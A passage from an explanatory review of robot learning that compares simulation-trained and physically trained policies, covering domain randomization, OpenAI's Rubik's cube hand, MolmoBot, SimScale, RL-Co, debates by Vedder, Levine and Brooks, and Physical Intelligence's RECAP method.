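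All three methods use physical data, but none requires the robot to fail. A motor's response to a harmless test movement can be as informative as its response during a fall, if the test covers the speeds and forces that matter.

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to make the machine behave more like the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) does this with a fast controller that makes each physical joint follow the simulated joint's behaviour. The paper reports a much larger gap between simulation and reality on robots the researchers built themselves than on commercial ones, which come with tuned settings and the manufacturer's simulation models.

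### Training for a range of possible machines

Domain randomization accepts that the simulator will be wrong and varies it during training. Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass, delay and lighting. Each rollout draws new settings from a chosen range, and training looks for the policy with the best average return:

maximize E[J(π; ξ)] over policies π

Developers hope the physical machine will look like one more variation, but a policy for many machines may not be the best one for any of them. In the example above, the motor strength k might be anything from 0.5 to 2. The correction u = −x removes the whole deviation in one step when k = 1, but when k = 2 it turns a deviation of 1 into −1, and the robot never settles. The gentler correction u = −0.8x settles every robot in the range, but when k = 1 it removes only 80% of the deviation at each step.

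The method can fail if the true settings lie outside the range or in a part of it that training rarely samples. But making every range very wide can produce a timid policy. Randomization also can't prepare a policy for something the simulator has no setting for, such as the damper in the drawer.

Adaptation during operation avoids some of this compromise. After one movement, a robot with a memory can calculate its own k from the command it gave and the change in x, then use the ideal correction u = −x/k. On real robots, a network can estimate many unknowns at once in a similar way. The simulator records the true settings, so developers can train the network to estimate them from the robot's recent movements. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the feedback changes only the policy's memory. Adaptation works best when training has included changes during a rollout, such as a load that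 suddenly becomes heavier. Its main weakness is that the robot has to start acting before it has learned much about its own body.

### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known test of these ideas. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to handle the cube. The policy earned 5 points for each completed move and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

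In earlier work, OpenAI's researchers had chosen the randomization ranges by hand and repeatedly tested the results on the robot, but for the cube they automated this choice. Training began in a single simulated environment that matched measurements of the physical hand. The program then repeatedly picked one setting, such as the size of the cube, and tested the policy at the edge of that setting's current range. The range grew if the policy did well enough and shrank if it did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (Earth's is about 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The policy had practised for a total of about 13,000 simulated years.

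In the physical test, the researchers gave each policy ten attempts at a fixed sequence of 43 moves, each a turn of one face or a flip of the whole cube. The sequence scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one.

| Training and sensing | Average moves completed | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
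| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest variation | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above, without sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full sequence in two of ten attempts, using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras had to measure those angles, it never completed the sequence. The comparison between hand-set and automatic randomization ranges is fair only for the two policies that trained for two weeks, and neither completed much of the sequence. The others trained for months while the team also improved the simulator and the network, so wider randomization explains only part of the gain.

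The policy also adapted as it worked. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and then recovered. A separate network could predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with more than 80% accuracy. On the physical hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in an attempt, when it had the least information about the cube. It could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, although they did not measure how often it did so.

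This is evidence against the physical claim, because the policy learned only from simulated drops of the cube. The developers still learned from physical testing that the simulated finger joints moved differently from the real ones, and correcting this improved performance significantly. They also had to redesign parts of the hand that kept breaking.

### Why walking became routine

Transfer has worked much more reliably for walking. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on physical robots without further training (zero-shot transfer). *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes simulation-only training as a widely used way to teach robots both to walk and to get up after a fall. It attributes successful transfer to measured or learned motor models,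 domain randomization and adaptation during operation. The Go1 project used the first two. It trained 4,096 simulated robots at once, with different body weights, starting positions and foot friction, on terrain that gradually became rougher.

Walking also suits simulation. The legs and most ground are close to rigid, so ordinary physics programs model them fairly well. Many walking policies don't need realistic images, since they use joint positions, the body's motion and sometimes the shape of the terrain. A robot can easily correct a slightly misplaced foot with its next step, whereas in the simulation lemma's worst case the loss from an error is permanent.

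Better hardware probably also helped. Older electric motors needed large gear reductions, which added friction and made the legs vulnerable to impacts. Newer motors use much smaller gear reductions, and the force they produce is almost proportional to the electric current. This makes them easier to control precisely and should make them easier to simulate.

These successes are strong evidence that a robot can learn to keep its balance without physically falling during training, but they don't show that it can learn without any physical data. *Physical AI* points out that "zero-shot" usually means only that the policy received no further training on the robot. Engineers may still have used physical measurements to adjust the simulator, or physical tests to choose between policies. Frey and colleagues note that walking robots still struggle to place their feet carefully on loose stones or branches,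 and that nobody can yet give formal safety guarantees for most of what these robots do.

Handling objects is harder because contact, soft materials and appearance matter more. Developers usually add some physical data for these tasks, often by co-training on simulated and physical data, although some policies trained only in simulation have transferred successfully.

### A video game played through a camera

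A video game has no soft materials or worn joints, but it can still show how much sensing and delay matter. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (July 2026), Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues trained agents to play the Atari game Breakout under three setups. The first agent received images directly from the game program, which waited for each action. The second watched the screen through a camera, but the game still waited. The third also used a camera, but the game ran continuously at normal speed on a second computer, which received the agent's actions through an electronic keyboard.

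The researchers converted each score to a scale on which random play is 0 and an average human player is 1:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then played 100 test games in the system where it had trained. The first agent averaged 11.6 over the middle half of its games, the second 0.65 and the third 0.49.

These figures show how well the same learning method worked in three settings after the same number of steps. They don't measure transfer, because no agent moved from one system to another. Most of the drop appeared when the camera replaced the direct images, while the game still waited for the agent. Training took about 0.3 days for the first agent, 8.2 for the second and 19.1 for the third.

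The researchers tested transfer separately by moving the first agent to the other two systems. Its score fell from 11.6 to about 0.01 with the camera and 0.02 with the camera and keyboard, hardly better than chance. The camera images were slightly darker, blurred and distorted, but a person could still have played with them. The agent had trained without domain randomization, so the experiment shows how large the gap can be when nobody tries to reduce it.

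A last test suggests that physical experience alone does not make a system robust. When the researchers shifted the camera image by five pixels, the two agents that had trained with a camera also dropped to about 0.02. They had learned from millions of real images and many real mistakes, but always with the camera in the same position. Variety in training may matter more here than whether the training is physical, although the study covers only one game and one learning method.

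### Whether simulated tests predict physical ones

The direct way to measure the gap is to run the same policy many times in both settings. Before doing so, engineers can replay the commands from a physical rollout in the simulator and calculate the average squared difference between the two sets of positions:

replay error = (1/T) Σ ‖simulated state − real state‖²

where T is the number of steps. This needs no new physical rollouts, but it checks the simulator only along paths that the robot has already taken, and it doesn't show how much reward the policy would lose.

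Developers often only need to know whether the policy that does best in simulation will also do best on the robot. A simulator can rank policies correctly even when the gap between simulated and real performance is large. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation and 45%, 40% and 35% on the robot, the simulated rates are double the real ones, but the order is the same. Researchers measure this agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and physical scores rise together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

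Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in Habitat and tested nine navigation policies in both. The correlation between success rates in the simulator and in the laboratory was only 0.18, largely because the simulator let robots slide along walls. A few changes to the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844. On a score that also rewarded short routes, the original simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, compared with 5 for the improved one. The researchers chose the changes to give a high correlation, so the correlation might be lower for new policies.

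When a simulator is poorly matched to the real task, better results in simulation can go with worse results on a physical robot. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reported a correlation of −0.475 between results on a general simulated benchmark and results on physical robots. The correlation was 0.895 for simulated versions of the same physical tasks.

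For newer robot models, simulators vary in how closely their rankings match those from physical tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the rankings of five vision-language-action models in three simulators with their rankings on a physical robot. It tested the models under changes to the lighting, layout, instruction wording or objects, using 1,115 physical rollouts in all. The average rank correlation was 0.400 for the SIMPLER simulator, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.700 for REALM. Only REALM also reproduced the physical ranking of the changes by how much they harmed the policies, with unfamiliar objects doing the most damage and changes in appearance the least.

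After the models trained briefly on data from REALM, the correlation between REALM's results and the physical results rose to 0.875. This is probably because the models had been failing partly due to the simulator's unfamiliar appearance, and such failures predict little about how they would do on a robot. Too much of this training can lower the correlation, because the models start to memorize particular movements. Five models are too few for much confidence, because in a single comparison about 12% of random orderings would correlate at 0.7 or more.

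Physical and simulated tests can also be combined. A method called SureSim, which *Physical AI* describes, runs some trials in both settings and uses them to correct a much larger number of simulated ones:

estimated real success = simulated success + average (real − simulated) in the paired trials

If a policy succeeds in 80% of a thousand simulated trials, and its success rate in the paired trials is 15 percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation, its estimated success rate on the robot is 65%. The method needed 20 to 25% fewer physical trials than testing on hardware alone to reach the same precision, a modest reduction. The correction applies only to the policy and conditions in the paired trials, so a new policy or a worn gripper requires new paired trials.

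## Robots trained mostly or wholly in simulation

In *MolmoB0T*, Deshpande, Guru and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called MolmoBot on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no recordings from physical robots. They wanted to challenge the view, held by many roboticists, that a policy needs at least some physical data to work on a physical robot. When told to put household objects in bowls, baskets and other places with a physical arm, MolmoBot succeeded in 95 of 120 attempts (79.2%). The strongest policy they compared it with was π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. It succeeded in 47 attempts (39.2%).

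### A program as the demonstrator

A planning program produced MolmoBot's demonstrations. For each object, it took a list of grasps worked out in advance, discarded those that were out of reach or would cause a collision, chose one of the rest, and planned a path. The researchers varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. They also added small errors to the program's movements so that the recordings covered situations slightly off the ideal path. If the program missed or dropped an object, it started again, and the recording kept both the mistake and the recovery. These retries were given three times the usual weight in training. The dataset contains 5,704 hours of robot time, and each demonstration cost one or two cents in computing.

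The policy builds on Molmo2, a model already trained on a large collection of images and text. Deshpande and colleagues froze the part that processes images so that it would not adapt too closely to the simulator's appearance. MolmoBot was trained without data from a physical robot, but it did benefit from passive data about the real world.

The researchers ran 30 attempts in each of four rooms. They also trained a policy on the simulated data, using the design of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, and compared it with the original π0.

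| Success on the physical robot | MolmoBot | π0.5 | π0 design, simulated robot data | π0, physical robot data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90% | 27% | 60% | 3% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 63% | 53% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 10% | 23% | 0% |
| Office | 70% | 57% | 50% | 13% |
| All rooms | 79.2% | 39.2% | 46.7% | 9.2% |

The last two columns compare the data most fairly, because the networks have the same design. The network trained on simulated data did much better, but camera position explains part of the difference. Most of the physical recordings used to adapt the π models to this robot came from a camera near the robot's shoulder, and only the kitchen had a similar view. In the kitchen, MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 shrank to two successes in 30 attempts. A version of MolmoBot that used only the current image reached 87% in the same room, so 30 attempts are too few to measure the lead precisely.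 The π0 design still did better in the kitchen with simulated data, at 53% compared with 20%.

Much of MolmoBot's advantage was therefore robustness to a moved camera, the change that had made the Breakout agents fail. Moving a camera takes almost no effort in a simulator, but a laboratory could also record physical demonstrations from many more camera positions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that variety matters than that simulated data are better.

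### From one mug to 160

*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the human contribution to one demonstration per task, also given in a simulator. In one of its three tasks, a robot picks up a mug with one arm, passes it to the other and hangs it on a rack. A person steered the simulated arms through this once, and software agents built on language models turned the recording into thousands of demonstrations.

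One agent searched the internet for pictures and dimensions of mugs, then wrote a program to generate mugs of different heights, widths and handle shapes. A second agent looked for common shapes that the program couldn't produce. A third checked the generated mugs for physical faults, such as a handle that didn't form a closed loop and so couldn't hang on a peg. Further agents adapted the person's movements to each mug and revised them until they worked in the simulator. Finally, an existing program called DexMimicGen adapted the successful movements to new starting positions.

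Policies trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task, with 10 simulated versions of the objects, scored an average of 57.6% on the physical robot. With 16,000 demonstrations and 160 versions, policies scored more than 96% on every task. None of the physical test objects had been used to build the training data.

These scores include credit for partly finished attempts. Passing the mug to the second arm earns half a point, and hanging it earns a full point. A score of 96% means the robot hung the mug in at least 92% of attempts, because the other 8% could add at most 4 percentage points at half credit. Another task, placing a pot on a cooktop, earned no partial credit.

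Dai and colleagues also trained policies on 60 physical demonstrations per task. These policies scored 30 percentage points lower on average than the SimScale policies, even though they had trained with three of the five sets of test objects. This compares human effort, not equal amounts of data, because the SimScale policies had thousands of simulated demonstrations.

The SimScale policies did not learn from recordings of a physical robot, but the simulator relied on physical measurements. The researchers measured the masses of the robot's parts and moved the joints of one arm back and forth for 12 seconds. They then used system identification to make the simulated motors respond like the real ones.

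### Correcting and searching for demonstrations

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, applied a similar approach to a humanoid robot that has to walk as well as handle objects. They photographed real scenes with a smartphone and built simulated copies. In these copies, people steered the robot through 45 demonstrations, which software expanded to 4,800. If the simulated robot stopped slightly out of position, the software could shift the furniture by the same amount and run the movement again to produce a usable demonstration. Policies trained only on this data completed the whole task in 66.7% of physical attempts on average. Policies trained on physical demonstrations in matching conditions scored 20 percentage points lower.

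*SkillWeaver* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) produces the demonstrations by trial and error. The researchers first used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train separate policies for picking up, placing, opening and closing. A model that interprets images and text then chose which of these skills to apply to which object. When a choice failed, the model could return to an earlier point in the simulation and try another. It also recorded its mistakes for use in later tasks. The researchers then trained a final policy to imitate the 39,100 successful sequences, and this policy could control a physical arm without further training.

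### What the successes leave open

All these final policies learned by imitation, so the experiments test the physical claim better than the feedback claim. The robots never physically attempted the tasks during training, so they had no physical failures to learn from, yet the policies worked on hardware. This is strong evidence against the physical claim for tasks of this kind.

The evidence on feedback is more mixed. SimScale's scores show that imitation alone can make a policy dependable at a narrow task. MolmoBot, which had to handle many objects in unfamiliar rooms, still failed one attempt in five, and the experiment didn't test whether practice would have reduced that rate. Deshpande and colleagues write that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work, including the policy's own failures and human interventions. SkillWeaver's demonstrations came from skills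 that had been learned from mistakes in simulation, so practice still played a part.

Most of the tasks involve moving rigid objects from one place to another. MolmoBot's data generator uses only objects that a simulator can model accurately, which excludes cloth and other soft materials, and the researchers leave tasks with more demanding contact to future work. Opening doors was much harder than moving objects. A version of MolmoBot trained only to open doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts but only 2 of 9 physical ones. Hardware faults, which occurred in five of the nine physical attempts, partly explain the low success rate. But two of the three doors had their handles on the right, which was rare in the training data, and the robot grasped those handles in only one of six attempts.

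The developers also relied on physical tests to find out what worked. MolmoBot's network can output either the position each joint should reach or the change from its current position. The two versions performed about equally well in simulation, but the one that outputs target positions did far better on the physical robot. Adding more types of object to the training data kept improving performance in simulation, while performance on the robot soon levelled off.

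In a more dramatic case, Dai and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model, to write programs to perform their tasks. The programs succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies trained on recordings of them almost always failed on the physical robot. The programs paused and changed speed unnaturally, and often reached for an object when it was out of the wrist camera's view. The researchers learned from the physical failures which demonstrations to use, even though they didn't train any policy on those failures directly.

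### What a little physical data adds

Developers don't have to choose between simulated and physical data. In co-training, one policy learns from both, usually by minimizing a weighted sum:

total error = α × error on simulated demonstrations + (1 − α) × error on physical demonstrations

The error measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the influence of the simulated data. This is still imitation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, added a second stage, in which the policy practises in the simulator while continuing to imitate physical demonstrations:

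training objective to minimize = reinforcement learning loss in simulation + β × error on physical demonstrations

The first term falls as the policy gets more reward in simulation. The second rises if this practice makes the policy worse at acting on images from the real robot, and β sets how strongly training corrects this. The researchers call the method RL-Co. For each task they used 20 to 50 successful physical demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. The table shows their results with π0.5.

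| Success on the physical robot | Physical demonstrations only | Co-training by imitation | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place an object | 71.9% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Push a cube as instructed | 0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Open a drawer | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Close a drawer | 35.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Average | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, averaged 9.1%, 40.0% and 64.0%. Shi and colleagues tested one trained policy per condition, with only 20 attempts for each drawer task, so the individual figures are uncertain. But both models improved by a large margin with practice, which supports the view that feedback from a policy's own actions is useful. All the failures in that practice were simulated, and the physical demonstrations contained only successes.

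The physical demonstrations probably mattered a great deal. In the pick-and-place task, a policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 10.9% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for RL-Co, even though the researchers had randomized its surroundings with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds. MolmoBot worked without physical demonstrations, but its training covered about 94,000 environments and also varied the camera, the objects and the physics. A few dozen physical demonstrations may replace much of that variety. These experiments did not test this directly, and they used different robots, tasks and training methods.

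Simulated data can also supplement physical training in a narrower way. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a robot can reach several plausible objects and must use the instruction to choose the right one. In a physical test, the robot reached the right object in 34 of 50 attempts when the benchmark's simulated data was added to training, compared with 28 of 50 without it. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about a quarter of such comparisons.

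### Vedder's case for practising in copies of real scenes

Kyle Vedder (2026), in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that simulated practice will become a standard part of robot training. He bases this on the history of language models, which developers first trained by imitation and later also by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding.

Vedder argues that imitation made language models confidently wrong, because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more closely than an admission of doubt does. He says it also left them with the faults that de Haan and Ortega and their colleagues described, such as treating their own earlier mistakes as evidence. He believes reinforcement learning mostly removed both problems because it scored whole attempts by their results.

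Vedder thinks robot models are still in the imitation stage and have similar problems with reliability. They also have much less data to imitate. Developers currently improve them with DAgger-style human corrections, but he thinks it is unworkable for people to correct a robot through every new task. He proposes reinforcement learning in what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". Developers would copy a real scene into a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practise there and then return it to the physical robot.

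Training in a simulated copy of a robot's future workplace lets the robot learn about some of that workplace without causing accidents there. Like any simulator, the copy also provides automatic resets and rewards. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes World Labs' acquisition of SceniX, which turns real robots and their surroundings into simulations for training and testing. The acquisition is evidence of commercial interest in this approach, but not of how well the trained policies perform.

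RL-Co and Zero-HLM each test only part of the proposal. RL-Co supports the part about practice, although its simulator only roughly matched the real table and its policies also needed physical demonstrations. Zero-HLM supports the part about copying scenes, but its policies learned by imitation.

SimScale's results suggest a difficulty with copying real scenes into simulation. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues compared it with, SimFoundry, reconstructs objects from a video of a real scene and generates variations on them. Policies trained on SimFoundry's data scored about 32 percentage points lower than SimScale's, and did worse on objects that weren't in the video. The researchers gave SimFoundry only one set of objects per task, so the result is evidence against copying too few scenes and doesn't show that a large collection of copies would fail.

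Vedder's preference for conventional simulators is less well supported. Sharma and colleagues found that practice in a learned world model improved a policy more than practice in copies of the scenes in SIMPLER, although the two methods used different rewards. The analogy with language models is also imperfect because a program can check a mathematical answer exactly but can only approximate physical contact.

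### Levine's objection to substitute data

Sergey Levine is a roboticist and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that robots need large amounts of real-world robot data. He compares substitutes for a robot's own experience, such as simulations, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers, to a spork, which is meant to work as both a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either.

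Levine argues that substitute data help only where they overlap with reality. A simulated mug is useful for learning a movement that would also work on a real mug, but a movement that relies on a fault in the simulator is useless. As models become more capable, they get better at telling the substitute from the real thing, so Levine expects the useful overlap to shrink. Developers can try to hide the differences from the model, but he thinks this would weaken it, because the ability to notice details also helps a large model generalize. He therefore accepts substitute data as an addition to real data but not as a replacement.

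MolmoBot and SimScale are counterexamples to the strongest version of this argument, since simulated robot data replaced physical demonstrations for their tasks. Other results fit Levine's account well. GPT-6 Astra's programs solved the simulated tasks in ways outside the overlap, and MolmoBot's training data covered only what its simulator could model. Freezing MolmoBot's image processing was also the kind of restriction he warns about. MolmoBot still performed well, but the main results don't show how much the restriction reduced its performance.

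Levine's prediction about more capable models is harder to judge, because these experiments mainly increased the amount of data. One reader of his essay suggested checking whether performance declines as training data become more synthetic. SimScale's physical scores rose when the researchers increased the simulated data sixteenfold, which counts against a general decline. But the policies had no physical demonstrations, so the simulated ones couldn't have displaced any, and the researchers didn't compare networks of increasing size.

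Another reader objected that real-world training is obviously best, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player, for example, can develop most of their skill in drills before facing strong opponents. RL-Co suggests that a few dozen physical demonstrations can greatly improve performance on simple tasks, though not enough for reliable success on all of them. Even if Levine is right that robots need much more real data, that data could consist of successful demonstrations, so his argument doesn't show that robots must fail in the physical world.

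### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks raised a different objection in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which mainly criticized the plan to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, and a person with numbed fingertips takes several times as long to light a match. Speech and image recognition systems could learn from huge collections of recorded data, but no comparable collection exists for touch. Brooks concluded that more video would not make robots dexterous, because video does not record what hands feel.

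The same concern applies to policies trained in simulation. MolmoBot and the SimScale policies receive camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, but no direct touch measurements. They can still put objects in bowls and hang mugs, so Brooks's argument doesn't rule out useful manipulation without touch. But their grippers only open and close, and their tasks don't involve turning an object between the fingers. OpenAI's robot hand turned a Rubik's cube in its fingers without touch sensing, but not reliably.

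Small errors during contact can also cause simpler grippers to fail. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a policy that learned to pick up objects in a simulator with a rigid gripper. When the physical table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper and no change to the training, it lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%. Brooks was therefore right to emphasize contact, but softer hardware can solve part of the problem without better data.

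For finer work, a robot may need touch sensors and training data that includes their measurements. That data would have to come from physical hands or from simulators that reproduce how skin or rubber deforms, which current simulators do poorly. A physical hand can record touch during successful grasps as well as failed ones, but an object has to slip for the hand to record what a slip feels like. An operator could cause the slip deliberately, using an object that doesn't break.

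## Reinforcement learning on physical robots

A robot that trains in the physical world learns from real physics, including effects that engineers didn't think to simulate. But each attempt runs in real time and wears the robot, and afterwards a person or an automated system has to reset the scene and judge the result.

Physical robots gather experience much more slowly than programs that train in simulation. Google needed two months and up to 14 robot arms to collect 800,000 attempts at picking up objects, while AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about ten minutes. Robots also wear out with use, so they need repairs and change physically while they are still learning.

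Grasping is unusually easy to evaluate. The robot can drop whatever it is holding, and software can compare camera images to check whether an object has appeared. There is no similar test for whether a shirt is neatly folded, so a person usually has to look.

### From grasping arms to human corrections

The Google arms were an early attempt at large-scale physical practice. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the 800,000 attempts. The network predicted the probability that the gripper would pick something up, given a camera image and a proposed movement. The software chose a movement by sampling 64 candidates, keeping the six most promising and sampling again near those. It repeated this search two to five times a second, so the arm could correct its aim as objects shifted. Like the world models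 described earlier, the network needed examples of failure as well as success.

The arms wore unevenly, so their fingers had slightly different shapes, and their cameras were in slightly different positions. Levine and colleagues consider this variety an advantage because it kept the network from depending on one exact gripper shape or camera position. Domain randomization produces the same kind of variety on purpose.

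Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used seven arms and about 580,000 grasps, collected over several weeks. Their network learned a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ · (highest Q available in the next situation)

where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later ones. A successful grasp earned 1, a failed one 0, and each step before the end cost 0.05. This lets the robot value actions that only prepare for a grasp. Suppose a mug stands against a wall, where a grasp would work 40% of the time, and pushing it away first would raise that to 90%. Grasping now is worth 0.4. If later rewards count fully, pushing first is worth −0.05 + 0.9 = 0.85, so the robot pushes. The trained policy did learn to reposition objects, probe them and try again after a slip, and it succeeded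 in 96% of grasps on objects it had not met in training.

Most of this skill came from old data. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a policy that learned only from recordings of earlier experiments succeeded in 86% of its grasps. Another 28,000 grasps, made while the policy was training, raised this to 96%, although they added only about 5% to the data. This suggests that a policy improves more from each of its current attempts than from each older one, even though the older recordings also contained robots' successes and failures.

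*DayDreamer* (2022) reduced the physical practice needed by training a world model on the robot's experience, then training the policy on the model's predictions. A four-legged robot learned from scratch to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour, without a conventional simulator. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects in 8 to 10 hours. The researchers warn that many hours of such training wear down the robots, which may then need repair. Physical practice can therefore be enough for learning to walk, but it isn't necessary, since other robots have learned to walk in simulation.

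*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that lets a person take over while the robot practises. It stores human demonstrations and corrections along with the robot's own attempts, and learns from all of them. HIL-SERL has become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares it with a newer method on five physical tasks, starting from 20 successful demonstrations of each. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several successors that fine-tune vision-language-action models in this way, but criticizes them for using reinforcement learning for the whole task and for not explicitly addressing robustness to visual change.

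### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence used practice on physical robots to train a large vision-language-action model, and called the result π\*0.6. According to the company's own account, *π\*0.6* (2025), it did so because demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but compounding errors make it very hard to get the robot to succeed every time. Training the robot to copy its own attempts would only teach it to repeat its mistakes.

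Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the paper *π\*0.6*, call their solution RECAP. It starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, which then learns from demonstrations of one particular task. The robot attempts that task many times. In some rollouts it works alone, and in others an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes. A person marks each rollout as a success or a failure, which determines the reward r at each step t:

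r = −1 at every step before the last

r = 0 at the last step if the rollout succeeded, or −C if it failed

In a successful rollout, the rewards still to come therefore add up to minus the number of steps remaining. A second, smaller network, called the value function, learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction. A value of −1,000 means the network predicts success in about 1,000 steps. Because C is a large number, the value falls much lower when failure looks likely.

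The value function then helps to judge individual actions. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next 50 steps with what the network had expected:

advantage = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + (value 50 steps later) − (value now)

Suppose a robot is about to pick up a portafilter, the handled basket that locks into an espresso machine, and the value is −1,000. It grips the handle well, and 50 steps later the value is −900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of what was expected. If it had gripped the handle at a bad angle, the value might be −1,200 and the advantage −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250. The robot may not get stuck until it tries to insert the portafilter, but the calculation assigns the negative advantage to the grip. The same calculation can identify good actions in a failed rollout and bad ones in a successful rollout.

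RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. Human corrections always get a positive label because the researchers assume the expert acted well. The policy then trains on all the data, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When the robot is deployed, this input is always "Advantage: positive".

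An example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot has used a firm grip 40% of the time and a loose grip 60% of the time, and that 80% of the firm grips and 20% of the loose ones were labeled positive. Firm grips labeled positive then make up 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of all the data, and loose grips labeled positive make up 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. A policy that imitates only the actions labeled positive will therefore grip firmly 0.32 / 0.44 = 73% of the time. If every action had the same label, the policy would still grip firmly 40% of the time, so RECAP, like the reinforcement rule given earlier, needs some attempts to go worse than others.

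Developers can repeat the whole cycle. In each round, both networks restart from their original pretrained versions and learn from all the data collected so far. The researchers found that this prevents the networks from drifting.

### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot with simple grippers and three cameras. They measured success rate and throughput (successes per hour). The table compares the final policies with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. For T-shirts and boxes, it instead shows progress over two rounds.

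| Task and time limit | Rollouts alone | Rollouts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 300 per round | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
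| Fold, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 600 per round | 360 per round | Throughput fell at first, then about doubled in the second round |

The final policies succeeded at least about 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. They also did better than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, which were trained without reinforcement learning.

For espresso, varied laundry and boxes, the improvement came from both practice and human corrections, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The T-shirt task shows the effect of practice more clearly, because the robot improved over two rounds without any new human demonstrations or corrections. Most of its gain was in speed. The researchers explain that corrections become hard to give once a robot is nearly as fast as its operators.

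Amin and colleagues (2026) added a direct test to the version of their paper they presented at a conference in July 2026. On the T-shirt task, a policy trained without the robot's own rollouts did worse than one trained on rollouts, demonstrations and corrections together. The 2025 version reports no corrections for that task, so the weaker policy may have been trained on little beyond demonstrations. They also say that the relative value of corrections and rollouts varies between tasks, and that using both generally works best.

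The robot's experience is also not enough without a good learning method. The researchers applied two established methods to the same T-shirt data: PPO, which uses a form of the reinforcement rule, and AWR, which imitates actions with a high advantage and largely ignores the rest. Neither improved much on the policy trained from demonstrations, and RECAP's throughput was far higher.

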